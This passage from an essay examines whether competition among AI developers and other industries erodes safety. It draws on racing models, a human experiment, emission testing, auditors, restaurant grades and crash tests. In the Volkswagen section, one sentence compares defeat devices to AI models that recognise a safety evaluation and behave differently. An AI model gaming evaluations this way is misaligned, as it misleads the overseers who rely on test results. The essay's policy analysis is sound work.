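The first row repeats the opening game. In the last row, each firm would rather let the other take the risk and learn from the result. If the chance of an unsafe system rises from 20% to 24% in that row, neither firm releases early, although each would earn more if both did (0.16 against 0.12). Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In terms of profits, at least, it is the opposite failure from a race to the bottom. The public may still prefer that the firms wait, since it bears much of the damage from an accident.

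### When two firms can keep a pause

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when such a pause could hold without government enforcement.

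In this model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Instead of racing, the firms can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

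In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on how two costs of pacing compare with the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up the danger of racing. If both firms pace, their profit growth is (1 − *g*)(α − β) lower than in a race. If only one firm paces, its profit growth drops by a larger amount, (1 − *g*)α.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing pays better even for the two firms together, and no lasting pause is possible.
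- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so an endless race can't be an equilibrium.
- Between the two values, racing and pacing can both sustain themselves. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, this range runs from 0.5 to 1.

Greater danger to the firms makes a pause easier to keep. Faster progress in safety does too, because a firm that slows down to let safety work keep up gives up less growth.

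Secrecy makes a pause harder to keep. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and if rivals can see only the released ones, a firm that breaks a pause can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of hazard, a pause may hold only if this delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found that information tends to raise the risk, but in their model teams learn how strong the others are before making a single choice, and a close race then leads them to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what their rival has done and can respond. Publishing benchmark scores is closer to the information in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while letting inspectors verify a pause is closer to that in Fudenberg and Koh's.

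Verification doesn't always help either. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms can stop for good but can't be sure that their rival is rational enough to stop too. If they have little trust in each other, they race until disaster strikes. If they have a moderate amount, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Being the first to stop becomes safe only when detection is fast enough.

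*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter firms at all. The opening game can illustrate why. Suppose an accident would hurt both companies equally, and the chance of one is 10% whether one company releases early or both do. If A is sure that B will release early, A faces the same 10% risk whatever it does. A therefore compares only 50 with 20, and the accident doesn't affect its choice, however terrible it would be.

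Tan's result depends on taking the rival's acceleration as given. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leading firm sets the level of danger, so it can make itself safer by slowing down. This seems to be the better description of a leader with a clear advantage. A developer in fourth place is closer to Tan's case, since pausing would barely change the risk.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

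*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. In its model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. If none occurs, the developers that arrive sooner are more likely to win a commercial prize.

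Delay gives safety research more time, so in this model it usually lowers the risk. A racing developer will accept another month of delay only if the month cuts the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. If one rule set the pace for all three, it would be worth waiting another month for a cut of just 0.25%, since they would arrive together and nobody could gain on the others.

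In the main scenario, racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

The 18 months is an assumption, not a forecast. Gan took it and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, and he set κ to produce that share. The model therefore estimates how much developers would slow down if a common rule replaced a race of the assumed speed, not how fast they would race.

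The 69-month figure also depends on a simplification that excludes income from customers during the takeoff and the public's losses from waiting from the developers' payoffs. Coordinated developers therefore have little reason to hurry, and they spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

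The benefit of coordination also depends heavily on how dangerous the race was to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, coordination lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ would lead the developers to race at the assumed speed.

Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In his model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because developers respond by racing harder. He therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which requires audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before. He finds that immediate sharing of all capability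 research would slow the race, because nobody could then get ahead.

### Whether one company's restraint slows its rivals

A developer considering a pause needs to know how its rivals would respond, and the models differ most on this question. In the opening game, B prefers to release early whatever A does, so if A holds back, A loses 20 and B gets a larger market.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A published policy would not count as a credible commitment if the firm could rewrite it.

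Gan finds that when one of his three developers cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two partly follow, reducing theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, roughly a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring. Smaller cuts can make rivals speed up. When *N* developers are racing about equally, a small cut by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps without winning it. With three developers the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small cut has no effect on the others. With four developers the threshold is 8.

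In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of competition on safety depends on what the rival plans to do after it catches up. In one example, a firm with a small lead can slow down and let its rival catch up. If both firms then pace themselves, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its advantage for a brief period of safety and earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

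The table for Choi and colleagues' model shows results on every side of the disagreement. When its rival holds back, a firm in the first row still releases early, a firm in the second row also holds back, and a firm in the last row releases because it has no one else's release to learn from. These firms differ only in the size of the head start, the similarity of their systems and the quality of their tests.

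A firm's restraint is most likely to spread when it has few rivals, when they can see that it is holding back, and when they fear that an accident would harm them too. It is unlikely to spread to a competitor that would gain a large and lasting share of the market by going ahead. Neither "if we pause, others will simply take our place" nor "if we lead, others will follow" is therefore a safe general rule.

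### People playing the race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online as rival companies to test how people behave in such a race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were tied.

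Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out everything a winning or tied player had earned. The maximum chance, which applied to someone who had played Unsafe in every round, was 60% for some pairs, 90% for others, and 10% for a group added later. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, while two who always chose Safe could expect 59.

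The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants did not play noticeably safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. Unsafe play was common in every group.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people tended to copy their rivals. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for that is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113).

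Both findings are exploratory, since the researchers found them after looking at the data, and a new experiment should test them. The researchers also warn against reading the pattern as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. Even if the copying is real, the experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. The participants' choices also couldn't hurt anyone outside the game. Still, the copying fits the models in which firms respond to each other better than it fits the opening game, where the rival's choice makes no difference.

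Simulated players are unlikely to be a good substitute for human ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game chose more extreme strategies than the human participants had.

### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that safety work slows a company down. More precisely, Askell and colleagues assume that it may add something to speed, but less than the same money would add elsewhere. This assumption fits the weapons tests in the earlier example better than the work on the bank's answers. The models are therefore a better guide to preventing catastrophes, the subject of most of them, than to everyday accuracy.

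Buyers play little part in these models. Gan leaves customers out of the developers' payoffs, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* profits depend only on capability until a disaster occurs. Choi and colleagues' model comes closest to rewarding safety, since a firm whose system proves unsafe leaves the market to its rival. But its customers don't choose the more careful firm beforehand or pay it a higher price. Because the models leave out such customers, they aren't evidence that such customers don't exist.

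*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends Armstrong's model, points out that a disaster in that model affects all firms equally. Many real accidents would hurt the company responsible far more than its competitors, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh, on the other hand, leave out losses to society and note that a pause would be easier to sustain if firms took those losses into account.

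Most of the comparisons are between competing firms and firms that coordinate to maximize their joint profit, but maximizing joint profit is not the same as doing what is best for the public. Choi and colleagues show that even a monopolist will release too early if it pays for too little of the damage. Its timing is right only when its liability equals *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm from an accident and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, it should pay for half of the harm. Merging all the developers into one would end the race, but the merged firm would still release too early if its liability were too low.

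The size of the first-mover advantage is an assumption too. Gan derives it from an assumed speed, and Choi and colleagues leave it as a variable. In the opening game, both companies release early if the first mover gets 61% of the market, and both wait if it gets 59%.

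## Evidence from environmental standards

Pollution, like an AI catastrophe, is mostly an externality. Drivers breathe little of their own exhaust, so they have little reason to pay extra for a cleaner car. Research on environmental regulation, unlike the racing models, can draw on decades of records of governments competing for industry and firms competing for customers.

### How California's car rules spread

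California began to control car pollution statewide in 1957, about a decade before the federal government did. As more states took up the issue in the 1960s, carmakers faced the prospect of different rules in each state. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but made an exception for California because of its head start. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling in the latest dispute over that exception.

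To use the exception, California must apply to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The state has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if the state doesn't need the standards to deal with "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with the federal provisions on car emissions. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and denied only one in full.

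In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own. These states must give carmakers two years' notice and copy the standards exactly, so a carmaker never has to design for more than two sets of rules. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of the standards. California's air regulator estimates that states that follow the standards account for 39.7% of new light-vehicle registrations.

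The federal government also copied most of its first emission standards from California. In 1988 California began to require onboard diagnostics, a computer system that detects faults in a car's emission controls, and Congress required it nationwide two years later.

Carmakers that refused to comply would have lost a large share of the American market, and they couldn't escape the rules by moving a factory, because the rules apply to cars sold in a state, wherever they are built. But carmakers still built some cars to a lower standard than California's, contrary to the usual account of the California effect. In 1993 a federal court noted that dealers in a state that adopted California's standards could sell only California-certified vehicles, a limit that would have had no effect if all new cars had met the standards. Much of the spread came from legislators copying the rules rather than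 from manufacturers wanting a single production line.

An episode in 2019 is better evidence that firms can maintain a standard themselves. The first Trump administration withdrew the part of a 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen then agreed with California to keep reducing emissions anyway. They had already invested in cleaner fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022, so the agreements were never tested over a long period without it.

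### The federal challenge since 2025

In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three newer waivers, which covered cars, trucks and engines, under the Congressional Review Act. The act lets the Senate repeal a federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most laws need. Congress's auditors and the Senate's parliamentarian concluded that a waiver is not a regulation and that the act didn't apply. Congress repealed all three waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025. One of the waivers had allowed California to end sales of new petrol cars after 2035. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026).

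A year later the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009, then two more on ships and harbour craft. On September 2, 2026, Howell ordered the agency to undo the referral of the first four. She found that the agency was inconsistent in treating the waivers as regulations in a report to Congress while denying in court that their status had changed. In early November, senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn her order, but the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the repeals (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). California and ten other states are still challenging the 2025 repeals in a separate case. In July 2026 an appeals court allowed three groups representing carmakers or car dealers to join that case (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*).

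The ratchet has held for California's older rules but has failed, for now, for its newest ones. Rules that Congress copied into federal law, such as the diagnostics rule, are the most secure because they no longer depend on a waiver. The newest rules required the most expensive changes and had the least time to influence carmakers' investments.

Courts have disagreed about how much those investments matter. In 2024 a federal appeals court saw no basis for concluding that carmakers would change their plans for the model years in question if a waiver ended, since redesigning cars takes years. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025, reasoning that ending California's rules would probably restore at least some of the sales that fuel producers had lost.

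The repeal also makes it harder to raise standards again. Once Congress has rejected a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a new law authorises it. A future administration that supports California's rules therefore could not simply grant the three waivers again.

In Bradford's account, companies can either adapt to a rule or leave the market. American carmakers could also ask a higher level of government to remove the rule. The European Union has no government above it, but California is subject to the federal government, and this would apply to the state's AI laws as much as to its car rules. Carmakers complied with California's rules because of the size of its market, but that did not make them want to keep the rules.

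### Whether states relax their rules to attract industry

Factories are harder for a state to regulate than cars because a company can build its next factory in another state and still sell to the same customers. One of the main arguments for federal environmental law was that states would otherwise weaken their standards to compete for factories.

*Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), by the law professor Richard Revesz, disputed the claim that competition between states pushes environmental standards too low. A state that accepts more pollution in return for jobs may be giving its residents what they want, just as a seller offers a cheaper product to customers who prefer one. If the same residents receive the wages and breathe the pollution, competition gives their government no reason to choose a standard that leaves them worse off. A federal minimum wouldn't end the competition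 either, because states could offer lower taxes or weaker protection for workers instead.

Revesz's argument is Winter's defence of Delaware applied to pollution, and it has the same limit. It fails when pollution drifts into the next state, which Revesz treated as a separate reason for federal rules. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would probably spread beyond the state or country that had regulated the model lightly, so his defence of competition offers little reassurance about such catastrophes.

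The economists Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet looked for signs of a race to the bottom in data from 1977 to 1994 on what manufacturers in each US state spent to reduce pollution (*Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States*, 2002). They found that states did respond to their neighbours, but mainly to those with relatively strict rules. If anything, this looks more like trading up.

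In *Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2003), Arik Levinson reviewed research on whether strict rules drive industry away and whether governments react to one another. Newer studies that followed the same places over time tended to find that regulation affected where industry invested, while many older ones had found little effect. States therefore had some reason to compete. But showing that their rules ended up too lax would also require knowing what level of protection was best for their residents.

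Economists call it strategic interaction when governments adjust their policies in response to each other, but this alone doesn't prove a race to the bottom. Suppose two states each respond to a percentage change in the other's inspections with a change half as large in the same direction. If the first state cuts inspections by 10%, the second cuts by 5%, the first by another 2.5%, and so on, until the total cuts level off at about 13% in the first state and 7% in the second. If the first state had instead raised inspections by 10%, the same responses would have produced increases of 13% and 7%. A statistical model that measured only the strength of the response would produce the same estimate in both cases. Neighbouring states may also move together without competing, for example because a recession has cut both their budgets.

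If states race to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its competitors should relax its enforcement to avoid losing investment, but a laxer state should not tighten up to match them. David Konisky looked for this asymmetry in a 2007 article summarised by Good Authority, a political science site. He used annual data from 1985 to 2000 on how states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste. States clearly responded to the states they compete with for investment, but without the asymmetry the theory predicts.

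Konisky's doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2007), helps explain this result. Some states weakened their enforcement under competition and others strengthened it, so an average over all states could hide a downward race among a few. His survey of state officials, *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, also found that regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. That sensitivity is necessary for a race but doesn't prove that one occurred.

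More recent work gives the pessimists more support. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. This time they found the asymmetric pattern, and in mining it was stronger under Republican presidents. The difference from the 2007 result may come from the longer period or from the inclusion of mining, where companies can choose which state to mine in next even though coal deposits are fixed in place.

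All of this enforcement took place under federal laws that applied in every state. Those laws limited how far a state could weaken its written rules, but a state could still send fewer inspectors, which a comparison of statutes alone would not show.

### Garages that compete for drivers

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When those drivers leave, the garage also loses their repair business, which is worth far more than the test fee.

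The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, a car's chance of passing was 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after they controlled for mileage, age, model and neighbourhood. About 93% of cars pass, so about 7,000 in every 100,000 fail. One more rival reduces that number by about 70, which means that roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passes instead.

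Garages aren't placed at random, and busy districts might simply have better-maintained cars. Several comparisons make that explanation unlikely.

- Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a utility, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing it from the car's computer shortly before the test. The computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. A car built between 1996 and 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, but a newer one was allowed only one, which made the trick harder. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
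- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition did not significantly raise the pass rate of their cars.
- New garages, which had few regular customers and often closed within a year, responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established ones did.

Competition accounts for only a small part of the cheating, however. Earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. The average garage in the New York data had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, which at 0.09 points each comes to about 2% of the cars that should fail. Rivals farther away may add to that figure. But garages with no rivals nearby also want their customers to come back, so competition worsened a conflict of interest that already existed.

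Carmakers may respond to competition in a similar way. Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that detected laboratory tests and changed how the cars ran so that they would pass. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating by carmakers. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models buyers could choose instead. As in New York, the evidence is a statistical link, not an experiment. The Volkswagen case also shows that a strict rule in a large market can fail if the product runs differently during a test. AI models that recognise a safety evaluation pose the same problem.

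### Auditors that factories cannot choose

The evidence about inspectors is stronger than a statistical link because it comes from an experiment. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year experiment in which one group of plants kept this system. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. A second team also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements to check whether the reports were true.

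Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Both groups faced the same legal limit, so better information alone was enough to reduce emissions.

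Because the researchers assigned plants to the two groups at random, differences between the plants are not a plausible explanation for the result. But the treatment changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the risk of detection together, so the result supports the whole package and doesn't show that central payment would work without the repeat measurements. It also doesn't measure the effect of having more auditors in the market. The treatment removed the plant's power to reward a lenient auditor, which is the same power that drivers have over garages in New York.

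### What decided the direction

Standards rose where sellers needed access to a market and its rules applied to the product wherever it was made, as with cars sold in California. Pollution law for factories and mines is more like company law, because owners can move their investment to another state.

AI regulation could resemble either kind of standard. A requirement for every model sold in a state is like a car standard, because the developer can't avoid it by moving. A requirement for how companies train models, or how they use them internally before release, is like a factory standard if it applies only to work done within the state. A legislature could make the training requirement more like a car standard by making safe training a condition of sale. But regulators would then need to verify what happened in a data centre, possibly in another country, whereas they can buy a car and test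 its exhaust.

The effect of competition also depended on whom the inspector had to please. Drivers wanted to pass and factories wanted a clean report, so competition among inspectors rewarded the lenient ones. An AI developer that hires its own safety auditor has the same influence, even if the law requires the audit. More auditing firms might then make audits less honest as well as cheaper. Gujarat responded to this problem by no longer letting companies choose or pay their auditors and by repeating some of the measurements. The evidence from New York's newer cars suggests that making the test harder to fake would be cheaper and would help with or without such a reform.

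None of these cases involved a large first-mover advantage. California gave carmakers two years' notice, and a garage gains nothing by testing a car before its rivals do. The environmental record is therefore good evidence on leniency and market access, but it has little bearing on whether an AI developer will shorten its tests to release first.

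## Evidence from product safety

A dirty exhaust mostly harms strangers, but a car that crumples badly in a crash injures its buyers. Competition might therefore make cars, toys and restaurant meals safer without regulation, if buyers can tell which ones are safe.

### When buyers can't tell good from bad

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of hidden quality, using second-hand cars as its example. Suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could judge the cars, every car could be sold at a profit to both sides. But only the owner knows how good a car is, so all the cars sell at one price.

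If that price is $1,000, owners offer only the cars that they value at less than $1,000. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, and the average one left is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car offered is worth less than that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

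Unlike the sellers in this example, a manufacturer can change the quality of what it sells. Akerlof points out that it has little reason to improve quality, because buyers judge sellers as a group and most of the reward goes to the group. Guarantees, brand names and licences can all help. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand lets disappointed customers avoid the seller next time. Guarantees and brands work only if customers notice the failure and know who is responsible.

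Disclosure is a more direct remedy. If the best seller can prove its quality cheaply, it will do so. The second-best seller then looks bad if it stays silent, so it discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and if it always happened, nobody would need to make disclosure compulsory. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions behind it, including that disclosure costs nothing, that quality has a single dimension and that buyers treat silence as a bad sign. In practice, many buyers don't notice when a seller discloses nothing.

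Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers had little to gain by revealing long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, since the news might have put people off smoking. Compulsory disclosure may lead a company to look for fewer problems, since it must publish whatever it finds. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that cuts back its studies of side effects.

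### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county already inspected restaurants about twice a year, but few diners learned the results. From January 1998, inspectors left a card with a large letter grade, A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Each city in the county decided whether its restaurants had to put the card in the window.

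Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where display was compulsory, after allowing for changes in the marking scheme. They rose by 3.25 points where display was optional, though restaurants in those cities may have expected it to become compulsory soon.

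Diners also responded to the cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A was nearly $15,000 a year.

The cards also changed the inspectors' behaviour, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Scores of exactly 90 suddenly became very common, and Jin and Leslie think that inspectors were overlooking a violation here and there to spare a restaurant a B. To find out whether hygiene had improved, they used hospital records, and estimated that compulsory grades had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

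*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) casts serious doubt on this last result. Ho and colleagues collected hospital data for a much longer period and added illness reports that doctors and laboratories had to file. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, linked to contaminated eggs, had struck the south of the state a few years before the cards and was fading when they were introduced. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which introduced no grades. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the other southern counties, as if those had introduced the cards, they got much the same "effect".

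In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that illness in Los Angeles declined relative to California as a whole, but agreed that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it would not explain why illness began to fall before 1998, or why it then fell further in Orange County than in Los Angeles.

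Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards still appear to have changed where people ate. But the hospital figures were the main evidence that restaurants had become much cleaner and had not just received more lenient scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores on Yelp, gives some independent support. It found that posting the scores in San Francisco lowered purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and that restaurants flagged with a special hygiene alert were less likely to earn a second one.

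### Crash tests

The American government has published crash-test results for new cars since the 1979 model year. Its first test crashed cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 more than the legal standard then required, and cars that did poorly could still be sold. Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme backed by governments and motoring clubs, published its first ratings in 1997. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, runs its own tests. The IIHS and the American government buy their test cars from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers don't choose the cars or pay the testers.

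Carmakers redesigned their cars in response to crash-test ratings. When Euro NCAP began, manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but within months the Volvo S40 had done so. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury models were rated acceptable or better. By 2016, according to the institute, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top rating.

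It is harder to show that ratings affected sales. The usual example is the Rover 100, which received one star in 1997 and went out of production within the year. But its basic design dated from 1980, so it might have been discontinued soon anyway. Redesigned cars also tend to be better in other ways, so a rise in sales after a good rating is weak evidence that the rating caused it. Manufacturers may have reacted more to fear of bad publicity than to any measured loss of customers, and that fear can be enough to make them improve safety.

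Ratings also encourage companies to focus on what the test measures. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might do this if someone graded them. Some carmakers did. The IIHS ran its 2012 test only on the driver's side, and when it tried the passenger side of seven small SUVs with top ratings, only one did equally well. The IIHS then began to rate that side too.

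From the start, Euro NCAP rated cars separately on how well they protected occupants and how badly they injured pedestrians. Pedestrian scores improved much more slowly than occupant scores. The same engineers were designing the cars for the same customers, but those customers cared a good deal more about harm to themselves and their passengers than about harm to pedestrians. The European Union made a minimum level of pedestrian protection compulsory for new models from 2005, and in 2009 Euro NCAP combined the scores so that a car could no longer get five stars while doing badly on pedestrian protection.

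According to Dranove and Jin, compulsory disclosure of rollover risk ratings in the United States in 2000 also helped bring about minimum rollover standards in 2005.

### Did safety fail to sell in 1956?

Ford advertised safety heavily for its 1956 models. It fitted stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries to the driver, and it sold seat belts and a padded dashboard as extras. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and for decades people in the industry repeated that "safety doesn't sell".

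The sales figures don't support the story. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, an exceptionally good year for the industry. From the 1955 to the 1956 model year, Ford's production fell by about 3% and Chevrolet's by about 8%, so Ford gained ground. This doesn't show that safety sold, either, since buyers also considered engines, styling and prices. Critics of the industry, including Ralph Nader, blamed the end of the campaign on pressure from General Motors. If they were right, the carmakers faced the same problem as cigarette makers, where one company's claim to be safer reminds everybody that the product is dangerous.

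### Airlines short of money

Airline passengers have even less evidence for judging safety than car buyers do. Large American airlines had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s. At that rate, someone who took 20 flights a year for 50 years would have roughly a 0.3% chance of being in an accident, so passengers have far too little experience of accidents to compare airlines by.

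In these conditions, a company short of money might spend less on safety and lose few customers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this with the records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. The estimate is imprecise when all airlines are compared together, but larger and more precise when each airline is compared with its own average. The link is therefore unlikely to exist simply because better-run airlines were both richer and safer. It seemed strongest at the smaller airlines and was not clear at the largest. Rose suggests that federal inspectors may have watched the largest airlines more closely.

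If competition cuts profits, it could lower safety even though no passenger chooses a careless airline. But Rose measured profit, not competition, and declined to draw a conclusion about the 1978 deregulation of fares and routes. The study found no rise in accident risk after deregulation.

Safety may also not decline steadily as a company's finances worsen. In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by BYU, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Perhaps companies are most tempted to cut back on safety when a small saving would be enough to meet a financial target. AI developers that are losing money might behave like Rose's small airlines, but this evidence concerns established companies that have to meet legal minimum safety standards.

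### How one toymaker's lead paint hurt the others

In 2007 the American consumer safety regulator recalled far more toys than in earlier years, mostly because of lead in the paint. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, counted 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, 80% more than in 2006. The published version, from 2012, gives 212. Almost all the recalled toys came from China, but so did almost all other toys on sale.

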